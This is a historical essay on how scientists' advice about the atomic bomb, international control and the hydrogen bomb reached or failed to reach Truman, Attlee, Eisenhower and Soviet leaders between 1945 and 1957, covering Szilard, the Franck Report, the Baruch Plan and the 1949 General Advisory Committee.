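On 6 June Stimson took the committee's suggestions to Truman. They called for all countries to make their atomic work public and for an international control committee to have full power to inspect. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might refuse, in which case the United States could build up enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless. The United States would disclose no secrets until control was in place. According to Burr, Stimson and Truman also agreed that any nuclear partnership with Moscow would depend on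 settling the Polish, Romanian, Yugoslav and Manchurian problems.

The inspection plan Truman heard clearly came from the Bush–Conant memorandum, but it had been distorted by so many conditions that the Soviet Union was unlikely ever to receive it as an offer. Within the committee, it had already lost to competing advice from Byrnes, who had influence with Truman.

The committee did adopt one of the scientists' recommendations. At the urging of Oppenheimer and others, it advised on 21 June that Truman should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and could suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". Officials then weakened this advice. The Anglo-American committee that managed the joint project discussed what Truman might say if Stalin asked for details, and its secretaries, Bundy and Makins, recorded the suggestion that he say he was not prepared to take the matter further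 at present. Stimson's position also hardened after he saw the Soviet delegation at the Potsdam conference in July. He told Truman that no control organisation could work if it had to rely on a police state, and that America might use its monopoly to change that state.

On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and remarked that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force, but said nothing about future talks. Stalin, who knew about the bomb from his spies, said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. This advice had passed the first four steps but failed at the fifth, because Truman carried it out in a way that defeated its purpose.

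### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Leo Szilard, the chief physicist at Chicago, no longer knew what the bomb was for. He saw no point in talking to Groves, Bush or Conant, and secrecy kept him from approaching anyone else in the government below Roosevelt. So he wrote Roosevelt a memorandum warning that using the bomb might start an arms race with Russia. He asked for a delay in using the bomb, a system of international controls, and a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could be heard.

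Szilard again asked Einstein for an introduction, but this time secrecy prevented him from telling Einstein why he needed it. He approached Roosevelt through the president's wife, who gave him an appointment for 8 May. Szilard expected a scolding when he showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, but Compton said he hoped Szilard would get the president to read it. Five minutes later, Compton's assistant brought the news that Roosevelt had died.

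Szilard had known many people who could reach Roosevelt, but he knew nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project as large as his must employ someone from Kansas City, the centre of Truman's political world, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Matt Connelly, Truman's appointments secretary, read the whole memorandum. "I see now this is a serious matter," he said, admitting that the Kansas City connection had made him suspicious. Truman had already decided that Szilard should see Byrnes, and Connelly arranged the meeting.

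At the end of May, Szilard went to Byrnes's home in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Chicago laboratory. They did not know why the president had sent them to a man who held no government office. Byrnes read the memorandum and they argued. When Szilard said that Russia might soon have a bomb, Byrnes answered that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard replied that a country of that size must have low-grade ore, which would be good enough. Nobody had mined it before because the market was for radium, and only rich deposits were worth mining for that.

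Byrnes also argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and that Russia might withdraw more readily from Eastern Europe if American power impressed it. "Well, you come from Hungary," he told Szilard, adding that Szilard would surely not want the Russians to stay there indefinitely. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that rattling the bomb would make Russia manageable. He thought the survival of two countries was at stake and was not inclined to worry about Hungary. He later conceded that Byrnes had a point about Congress, because he came to think that governments make policy only when they are under pressure to do so.

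The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) states that Byrnes flatly refused to pass the memorandum to Truman. Szilard does not mention a refusal, and it would have made little difference, because Truman had delegated the question to Byrnes. Although the memorandum did not reach the president, it reached the adviser whose opinion counted. Byrnes understood the argument but preferred Groves's, and he then took his views back to the Interim Committee, which met on 31 May.

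### The Franck Report

Groves was furious about the visit. He summoned Bartky and told him that Szilard had committed a grave breach of security by handing Byrnes a secret document. To calm things down, Szilard says, Compton moved the discussion into a formal committee, chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck, to consider whether and how to use the bomb.

Franck's committee finished its report, written mostly by Eugene Rabinowitch, on 11 June. The committee warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years, and that the United States would be more exposed than most because its people and industry were crowded into a few large cities. It expected the arms race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" that nuclear weapons existed. The committee believed that only an agreement on control could prevent such a race, and that a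 surprise attack on Japan would damage the trust this required. It therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world over an uninhabited area, and asked the government to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range national policy rather than military expediency.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck the Secretary was out of town, and Franck had to leave the report with an assistant. Compton added a covering note, objecting that the committee had overlooked the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also said that if the bomb went unused in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

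Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect, and says Compton was wrong to claim that the committee had ignored these points. Burr reads the note more kindly, because Compton also urged Stimson to study the report. Compton had encouraged Szilard in April, too. Whatever Compton intended, Stimson's office received the report with his objections on top. He directed the laboratory that had produced it, and he assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would look into the matter.

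Compton sat on that panel with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, and four days later they reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although they wanted to tell the main allies first. Szilard had already argued with Oppenheimer about this in Washington. Oppenheimer thought the Russians would understand if the Americans told them what they meant to do and then did it, and Szilard replied that they would understand it "only too well".

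The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. He probably knew what was in it, since his assistant George Harrison summarised the arguments for him on 26 June. By then the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, and a panel of four of the country's best-known physicists had given Stimson an opinion contrary to the report's. The report failed at the first step because it did not reach Truman. If it had reached him, it would still have faced the panel's opinion at the fourth step. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, who could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody but never got an answer.

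### The July petition

Szilard now gave up hope of changing the decision but still wanted scientists to put their opposition on record. On 3 July he circulated a petition asking Truman, on moral grounds, not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. Fifty-nine people signed it, including the leading physicists at Chicago but almost no chemists. Several chemists told him that the only question was which course would save more lives.

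Szilard wrote a milder version, dated 17 July, for those who found his first version too strong, and 70 people signed it. *Szilard Petition* (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. It addressed international control only indirectly, warning that if rival powers came to possess such weapons without control, every city would be in danger of sudden annihilation, and that the United States would find it harder to prevent this if it had set the example by using the bomb.

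Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House. Franck and others would sign only if it went through regular channels, and Szilard gave in, although he suspected that officials would hold it until the war was over. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. On 24 July Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and asked him to act quickly. Compton enclosed a poll of 150 Chicago scientists and said he shared their most popular choice, a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

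Nichols gave the papers to Groves on 25 July, the day the government settled the order to bomb Japan. Groves kept them until 1 August, then sent them by messenger to Stimson's office, where they stayed. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained the following year that the proper authorities had already settled the question, and that sending the petition on would have served "no useful purpose", particularly since Truman was out of the country.

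Szilard's petition failed at the first step. It went through the regular channel and so depended on the people whose policy it attacked. Groves had both a motive to delay it and the authority to do so. After the bombing, Szilard had the text declassified, and Groves tried to have it classified again. The Army wrote that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

### From Stimson's last memorandum to the Moscow conference

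Hiroshima made the bomb public, and by September Stimson had changed his mind again. On the 11th, about to retire, he sent Truman a memorandum (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, 1945). In the covering letter he recalled that at Potsdam he had doubted whether America could safely share the bomb with Russia while it was a police state. He still wanted Russia to change, but no longer thought the bomb could be used to bring that about. He now proposed a "covenant" between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that retirement made it easier for him to support an idealistic policy, which may partly explain the change. His fear of the bomb had also grown since he had seen what it did.

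The cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September without settling anything, and Truman asked everyone present to write down his views. Stimson had written access to the president and a hearing in full cabinet, as good a channel as any adviser gets, but his colleagues still had to ask what he meant. He had opened with the phrase "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia", which a minister could easily have taken to mean handing it over. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* explained again that Stimson wanted to consult Britain and then approach Russia about an agreement to limit the bomb as a weapon and encourage peaceful development.

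Bush did better that November with a staged plan for Byrnes, now Secretary of State. First, all nations would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, and the United Nations would set up inspection. In the last stage, they would confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes, which meant that the United States would give up its bombs. The stages protected both sides against bad faith, because neither had to take the next risk until the other had kept its word.

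Byrnes accepted a modified version of Bush's proposal in December. He had come round to talks because he found that possessing the bomb did not make the Soviets any easier to deal with, rather than because of Szilard's arguments. But State Department officials had altered Bush's text, and the draft that Byrnes took to the Moscow conference allowed the parties to begin a new stage before completing the last one, which removed much of the plan's protection. Byrnes had also kept several powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of the discussion, and they began working to undermine him. The conference still agreed on a United Nations commission to study control, and the United States needed a policy to put before it.

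### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Oppenheimer met Truman in October 1945. By the usual account, he said he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman took it badly. Oppenheimer influenced policy through a committee that Byrnes set up in January 1946, partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led it with David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. They asked a small group of consultants to draft a plan.

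Most of the consultants came from business and public administration, so Oppenheimer began by teaching them how reactors and bombs work. Lilienthal and Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, already knew something of the scientists' thinking because they had attended a three-day conference on control and inspection in Chicago, held at Szilard's suggestion soon after Hiroshima. Szilard thought the wisest remarks came from a former official named Weiner, who predicted that there would be no agreement on inspection, that only America would have the bomb for some years, and that Russia would then get it too. The consultants worked harder to understand the subject than any political leader had, and they then had to persuade people who had not had Oppenheimer's lessons to accept their conclusions.

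The Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone would not work while states owned the plants that made bomb material, so it proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would run every uranium mine and refinery and every plant that produced bomb material, and would research both weapons and peaceful uses. States would keep their laboratories and civil power stations under licence.

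The consultants also planned for the scheme's possible collapse. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if governments seized the plants on their soil, none would gain a decisive advantage. The United States would hand over its plants, materials and bombs in phases, but would continue making bombs until the authority existed. The Soviet Union could fairly object that it would have to accept foreign control of its mines while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

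The plan, though written by experts, also contained a technical mistake that only experts could have caught. Civil power stations needed nuclear fuel, and the consultants expected the authority to supply it in "denatured" form, treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. The error mattered because the consultants had divided the industry into dangerous and safe parts, and had counted national power stations as safe. Without denaturing, either the authority would have to own the power stations too, or the world would have to rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had just rejected.

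The consultants finished their report in March 1946, and it leaked almost at once. Atomic scientists campaigned for it, and Acheson persuaded much of the State Department to support it. Fear of the bomb and the experience of the war had made people receptive to schemes that would normally have looked naive. But the timing was poor, because in February and March Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring and saw the Soviet Union miss its deadline for leaving Iran.

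### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he rewrote it between March and June. He kept the authority but returned mining and refining to private industry. The authority would own only what was potentially dangerous to world security and would license or inspect the rest. Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack. Under his plan, no Security Council member could veto its own punishment in atomic matters.

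He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviets would have revealed where their uranium and industry were before the Americans revealed anything comparable, and the United States could then have stopped the process without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put immediate disarmament first and included no controls on raw materials or research.

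| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The international authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them and the authority inspects or licenses | No international control |
| First move | States set up the authority, then America hands over its bombs in phases | A survey of Soviet resources | All bombs destroyed within three months of the treaty taking force |
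| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Left to each state's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished in atomic matters | Kept |

The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

### Whether the changes ruined the plan

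There is a good case against Baruch. His proposal to abolish the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse and gained him nothing. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others could only have threatened war, which they could have done under any voting rules. The survey was worse, since it would have required a suspicious government to expose itself first. Baruch and his associates also did not try very hard to reach agreement. They thought the plan was the most that America could safely offer, and would have been content to see it fail and leave America dominant for decades. Some historians go further and regard the plan as propaganda from the start.

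Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless judge that several causes were each enough to make the negotiations fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world. By mid-1946 Truman had decided that concessions would not stop an aggressive Soviet policy, and his administration was negotiating mainly for show. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. Both countries kept developing bombs throughout the talks.

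This judgement is convincing for 1946. Even if Baruch had presented the Acheson–Lilienthal Report unchanged, Stalin would have had to surrender his mines to an international body and trust the Americans to disarm later, and nothing Gromyko said suggests that he would have agreed. The judgement is less certain about what the Soviets would have accepted earlier, because historians have had far less Soviet evidence to work with, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Nobody put a serious proposal to Stalin in 1944 or at Potsdam, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and he had no failed negotiation to hold against the Americans. He might well have refused then too, though a refusal would have done less damage than it did in 1946.

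Baruch distorted the proposal before it reached the commission, but it failed at the fifth step because it needed a foreign government's consent, which no American adviser could secure. Oppenheimer accepted this sooner than many of his admirers. By mid-1947 he had gone to see Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

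## 1945–1954: Dissenting scientists and the British, Soviet and hydrogen bombs

Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, already believed in international control. On 28 August 1945 he wrote in a memorandum for his Cabinet that "only a bold course can save civilisation", and a month later he sent Truman a similar letter, as The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’* recounts. Truman's replies were soothing but committed him to little, according to *What's the context* (2022), a British government history. In January 1947 Attlee's government decided to build its own bomb, against the advice of the physicist Patrick Blackett.

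### Blackett and Attlee

Blackett sat on the Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, which Attlee set up in August 1945 under Sir John Anderson. By the usual account, Blackett argued in a November memorandum that making atomic bombs would leave Britain less secure in the long run, and Attlee dismissed him as a layman in political and military matters.

That was harsh on Blackett, who probably knew more than most ministers about how new weapons perform in war. The catalogue of his papers, the Centre for Scientific Archives' *Blackett Patrick Maynard Stuart* (2024), lists wartime files on bombing policy, the campaign against the U-boats, and a Chiefs of Staff subcommittee on future weapons.

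His committee, though, had a narrow job. When Attlee announced it, Churchill asked him to make clear that it would deal with technical matters and not with the main policy (Hansard's *HC Deb 21 August 1945 vol 413 cc441-4* (1945)). Hansard records that in October, when an MP asked whether the government would listen to scientists who wanted to share information with wartime allies, Attlee cited the same committee as proof that it gave "due weight" to their views. As a member, Blackett could advise on how to develop atomic energy, but decisions about a bomb were left to ministers.

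Blackett still had access to the prime minister. On 11 November 1946 he sent Attlee "the note I promised you" about what policy to adopt if the talks in the UN Atomic Energy Commission broke down (Blackett (1946), in *Blackett's copy of letter to Clement Attlee*). The wording suggests that they had discussed it. About eight weeks later ministers chose to build the bomb anyway. By then Congress had passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies, and American officials were objecting to a nuclear plant in Britain. The American refusal to share gave Attlee a reason to want a British bomb that Blackett could not easily answer with his argument about long-term security.

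### The advocates reach Truman first

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make heavy forms of hydrogen fuse. The main fuel, deuterium, is cheap, and a designer can make the explosion larger by adding more of it. Tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen that helps start the reaction, is very hard to produce.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the scientists who later fought over the hydrogen bomb had already changed their minds about it more than once. In September 1945 the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers recommended against developing it, and Arthur Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. After the Baruch Plan failed, Compton and Enrico Fermi came to favour work on the weapon, and Robert Oppenheimer went along uneasily. Little work followed. Edward Teller recalled that only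 three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for eight, two and one months respectively. Truman seems to have been unaware of the work.

In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Lewis Strauss was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme from the Army. On 5 October he proposed an effort on the hydrogen bomb comparable to the Manhattan Project. He took his memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and gave it to the secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman within days. Truman therefore probably first considered the hydrogen bomb seriously as a proposal for a crash programme, before the commission's scientific advisers had met to discuss it.

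Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, were campaigning independently. After consulting Teller and others at Los Alamos, they had lunch with McMahon on 10 October and told him that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead. They pointed to the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza, a leading authority on the light elements, and argued that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to skip to the next weapon. This evidence was poor, as Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project nearly four years earlier. But a week later McMahon warned the commission that there was "reason to fear" a top-priority Soviet programme.

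### The advice of October 1949

The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington at the end of October 1949. The committee had a formal right to advise the commission, which advised the president.

All eight opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They estimated that an imaginative and concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, and the weapon would devastate hundreds of square miles. They expected it to carry the policy of killing civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. They also asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon to explain its decision to the public.

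The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote in the majority annex that the country should never produce a super bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also thought that American work on it would not deter the Russians from building one, and that the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Russians used theirs. They argued that the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war by holding back.

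Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to go beyond setting an example by announcing that developing it was wrong and inviting other nations to join in "a solemn pledge" not to proceed. The pledge needed no inspectors because a country could not be sure its bomb would work without a test, and other countries could very probably detect preparations advanced enough to lead to one. This form of international control therefore avoided the need for foreign access to Soviet territory, which had been the hardest problem in every scheme since 1944. Its weakness was that a state could design a bomb in secret and break the pledge only when it was ready to test.

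Galison and Bernstein criticise the report for not making this disagreement clear. Fermi and Rabi held that American restraint should depend on Soviet restraint, which implied that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would matter, but the majority had said it would not. The committee also never explained why it had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947 and now opposed it. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's committee for liaison with the commission, could not see why anyone should make such a fuss about speeding up an existing programme.

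### Two months of lobbying

Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology and a member of the majority, tried in December to show that the Super would not even save much over atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. For any realistic target, he reckoned, about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. It would therefore replace thirty atomic bombs but use the resources for at least eight. After allowing for other expenses, he found it only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed, though a general might well have taken even that as an argument for building it.

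McMahon disputed the moral case against the Super, asking Truman how one bomb that might scorch 1,000 square miles differed ethically from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. He was willing to give the weapon up in exchange for "a just and enforceable system of control", but he wanted America to have it first. Teller had held a similar view since 1945, when he told Fermi that control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of what they had to control.

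The committee's advice reached Truman through the commission, which weakened it. On 9 November the five commissioners split three to two against the weapon and sent him a joint statement with their separate opinions. Strauss had tried to win over Henry Smyth, the physicist among them, with three written questions. Smyth answered "yes" when asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. To the third question, whether America could then afford not to have one, he replied "I don't know" and asked whether America could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible.

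Meanwhile, supporters of the hydrogen bomb made their case by other routes. Karl Compton, who chaired the Defense Department's research board, wrote to Truman on the day the commission split. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Two days later, Strauss wrote to Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds.

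Rabi later regretted that the committee's members had gone home after their meeting, and he accused the other scientists of breaking the rules by lobbying. His complaint is partly fair, but Oppenheimer was lobbying as well. Galison and Bernstein suggest his opponents would have replied that they lacked his formal channels to power and had to create their own.

Secrecy put the bomb's opponents at a disadvantage. After *The Washington Post* reported the dispute on 18 November, Truman forbade government employees and advising scientists to discuss it publicly. In January Senator Tom Connally, Bernard Baruch and scientists without government posts publicly urged him to build the bomb, while the committee's members kept silent.

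Truman had asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal, now chairman of the commission, who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who supported it; and Dean Acheson, now Secretary of State. Acheson's opinion was likely to decide the matter because Truman trusted him. Acheson met Oppenheimer, who had worked with him on international control, and came away unconvinced. According to an aide, he asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. This was a fair objection to the majority's position but not to Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which would have asked the Soviet government to commit itself too. Oppenheimer was so discouraged that he gave up his plan to appeal to Truman directly.

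### Seven minutes on 31 January 1950

By late January Truman had read a second paper from the Joint Chiefs, which he thought "made a lot of sense". Smyth was wavering, and another commissioner who had opposed the weapon said he no longer knew what he thought. On the 31st Acheson, Johnson and a reluctant Lilienthal agreed to recommend going ahead at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted to advise Truman to put off any decision about production, but he dropped the idea when Johnson objected.

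They took the recommendation to the White House that day and met with Truman for seven minutes. In the version usually told, he asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. The Soviet ability to build a hydrogen bomb was central to the advocates' case, but it was also Fermi and Rabi's reason for seeking a pledge, so Truman's question did not settle their argument. Smyth had seen in November that the same facts could lead to either conclusion.

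Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's decision virtually inevitable, given his inclinations, his respect for Acheson and the pressure from Congress. The committee's advice had reached him, but it failed at the fourth step because he followed rival advice, not because it was vague or obscure. A poll taken that week found 73 per cent of Americans in favour of the bomb and 18 per cent against, although about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

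In public Truman said only that he had told the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, working with Fermi, calculated that the fusion reaction would die out, and estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. In March 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different method, in which X-rays from an atomic bomb compress the hydrogen fuel. Oppenheimer called the new design "technically sweet" and supported it.

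The committee had judged the technical prospects well. It doubted the existing design but still expected success within five years, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device after three. Lawrence and Alvarez had been wrong about a Soviet lead. But being right on these points did little to help the committee, because Truman's decision did not depend on them.

### The disarmament panel of 1952

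In the spring of 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants to look at long-term prospects for arms control. They were Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two former State Department officials, Joseph Johnson and John Dickey. McGeorge Bundy, a young Harvard professor, became their secretary. The military had scheduled the first full test of a hydrogen device for that autumn.

The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that Bush brought up the test at a meeting on 6 May. He suggested, only as an illustration, telling the Soviets that America would not test a hydrogen bomb if they gave the same assurance. This would show whether they kept their word without inspections of their territory. Dulles suggested that each side open a single factory to neutral inspectors as a trial.

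John Ferguson, an official on the department's planning staff, doubted Bush's idea. The United States had been telling the United Nations that disclosure and verification had to come before any disarmament, and if it now proposed an agreement with neither, other countries might conclude that they were not essential. In a sense, the American insistence on inspection, which scientists had done much to shape, had become an obstacle to the one agreement that did not need inspection.

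The consultants developed Bush's illustration into a formal argument for postponing the autumn test and seeking a ban on all thermonuclear tests. They reasoned that neither country could develop the weapon without testing, and that an agreement would be easier to reach before the first explosion. Acheson had not expected this proposal from a panel on long-term questions.

By September the consultants were unsure whether to submit a report at all. A memorandum from the Truman Library (1952) records Dulles telling Acheson that Oppenheimer and Dickey wanted to see him about it. They feared that someone like the Alsops, two brothers who wrote a well-informed newspaper column, would keep prying until the report's contents leaked.

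The proposal found no support in Washington. Acheson was best placed to take the panel's case to Truman, but he did not believe in it and, like the military leaders, wanted the bomb. Smyth, who had opposed the weapon in 1949, was now sketching ways to exploit the test for psychological effect. Truman himself tried to delay the test, but only until after the presidential election, to keep it out of the campaign. He failed because the commission's advisers thought even a short postponement too wasteful. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote.

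The newsletter writer johnw says in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* that Eisenhower, Truman's successor, heard an account of the panel's more general report to the Secretary of State. By then the device had gone off, so the proposal to postpone the test was useless.

### Whether there was a chance to miss

Bundy wrote in 1982 of a missed chance to stop the hydrogen bomb, and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also argued that America might have prevented the race to build it. Galison and Bernstein cite test dates that support this view. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the Soviet Union did not test its first true hydrogen bomb until November 1955. America had been ahead, as Oppenheimer and Bush believed in 1952, and could have waited for a Soviet reply.

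The usual reply is that Stalin would have refused, or would have agreed and carried on in secret. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, believed that Stalin and his circle would have seen American restraint as a trick or weakness. The Soviet programme was also well advanced, and in August 1953, only nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion.

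Stalin probably would have refused. That is a weaker objection to Bush's proposal than to the Baruch Plan, because America would not have had to reveal or give up anything to ask. A refusal would have delayed the American test by some months, and if the Soviets had accepted and then cheated, their test would have revealed it. Stalin also died in March 1953, four months after the American test, so a postponement of even six months would have left the decision to his successors. Nobody in Washington could have planned on his death, and there is no way of knowing whether his successors would have answered differently.

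### What happened to the dissenters

In 1952 four chemists who supported the hydrogen bomb wrote to Truman to oppose another term for Oppenheimer on the General Advisory Committee. Teller told the FBI he hoped Oppenheimer would lose his advisory posts. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer.

Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953. That November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, citing, among other things, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the security hearing the following spring, Teller, who would advise Ronald Reagan decades later, said he wanted the country's interests in hands "which I understand better, and therefore trust more". The commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954. Scientists who advised against a weapon now had to consider that someone might later use their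 advice to question their loyalty.

In May 1954 Eisenhower faced a problem the committee had foreseen. The American bomb tested in March had exploded with nearly twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one man died. Strong protests made Eisenhower worry that the world thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He seriously considered proposing a halt to tests and asked his National Security Council if there was no way out of a future of "more and more bombs". On 23 June he learned that Strauss, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs all firmly opposed a halt, and he reluctantly gave way. The scientists who might have argued for a halt had lost their positions by then.

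### The Soviet side

Soviet physicists had no equivalent of the General Advisory Committee. According to historians of the Soviet project, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police apparatus, in charge of the bomb, and the physicists normally dealt with Beria. Igor Kurchatov, their scientific director, seldom saw Stalin. In the autumn of 1945, Kapitza wrote directly to Stalin to complain about how Beria ran the project and to ask to leave it. Stalin let him leave, and the following year Kapitza lost his institute. Kapitza had complained only about management, so a colleague who wanted to question the bomb itself had reason to fear worse.

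Stalin and Beria were both dead by the end of 1953. In the spring of 1954, shortly after the American test in the Pacific, Kurchatov and several other leading physicists drafted an article with the minister in charge of the nuclear industry. They warned that a war fought with the new weapons could end life on Earth. They meant it as a public reply to Eisenhower's December 1953 plan for the peaceful use of atomic energy. The minister sent the draft to the party leaders.

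The physicists had an official channel and a minister's backing, and no rival scientists disputed the danger, but the political situation was unfavourable and their article was never published. In March the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, had said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. This contradicted the party's doctrine that only capitalism would perish, and he retracted the statement in April.

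## 1957–1963: Standing science advisers and the nuclear test ban

Eisenhower had wanted to stop nuclear tests since 1954, but he still relied heavily on Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. On 9 August, Strauss (1957) noted in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that the president did not want to decide on the next test series or the disarmament talks without hearing Strauss's view.

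On 24 June 1957 Strauss took three weapons physicists to see President Eisenhower for about 45 minutes, as TIME reported. Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller had both campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and Mark Mills headed the theoretical division at the Livermore weapons laboratory. In October Eisenhower said he had seen them because Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked him to, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), although Strauss usually gets the credit for arranging the visit.

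The physicists reported that they could make "clean" hydrogen bombs. Most of a hydrogen bomb's fallout comes from uranium that splits, much of it in a jacket around the fusion fuel, so making the jacket from something else reduces the fallout. The physicists wanted to keep testing so that they could finish developing these bombs. By the usual account, Teller also said that the Soviets could hide tests, so a ban would restrain only the side that obeyed it.

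Eisenhower was impressed, and at the end of the meeting he suggested sharing the technology with "the other fellow". Outside the office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would not be a good idea. Two days later, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" at a news conference, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history of the weapons scientists, *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also heard the physicists' case and wrote to Eisenhower, urging him not to change his position on a test ban.

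Weapons designers already knew of drawbacks to clean bombs that Eisenhower does not seem to have understood. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as an ordinary one, too much for the missiles then being designed. Any hydrogen bomb also releases neutrons that make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned that making a bomb cleaner always reduced its power, but Strauss ignored him.

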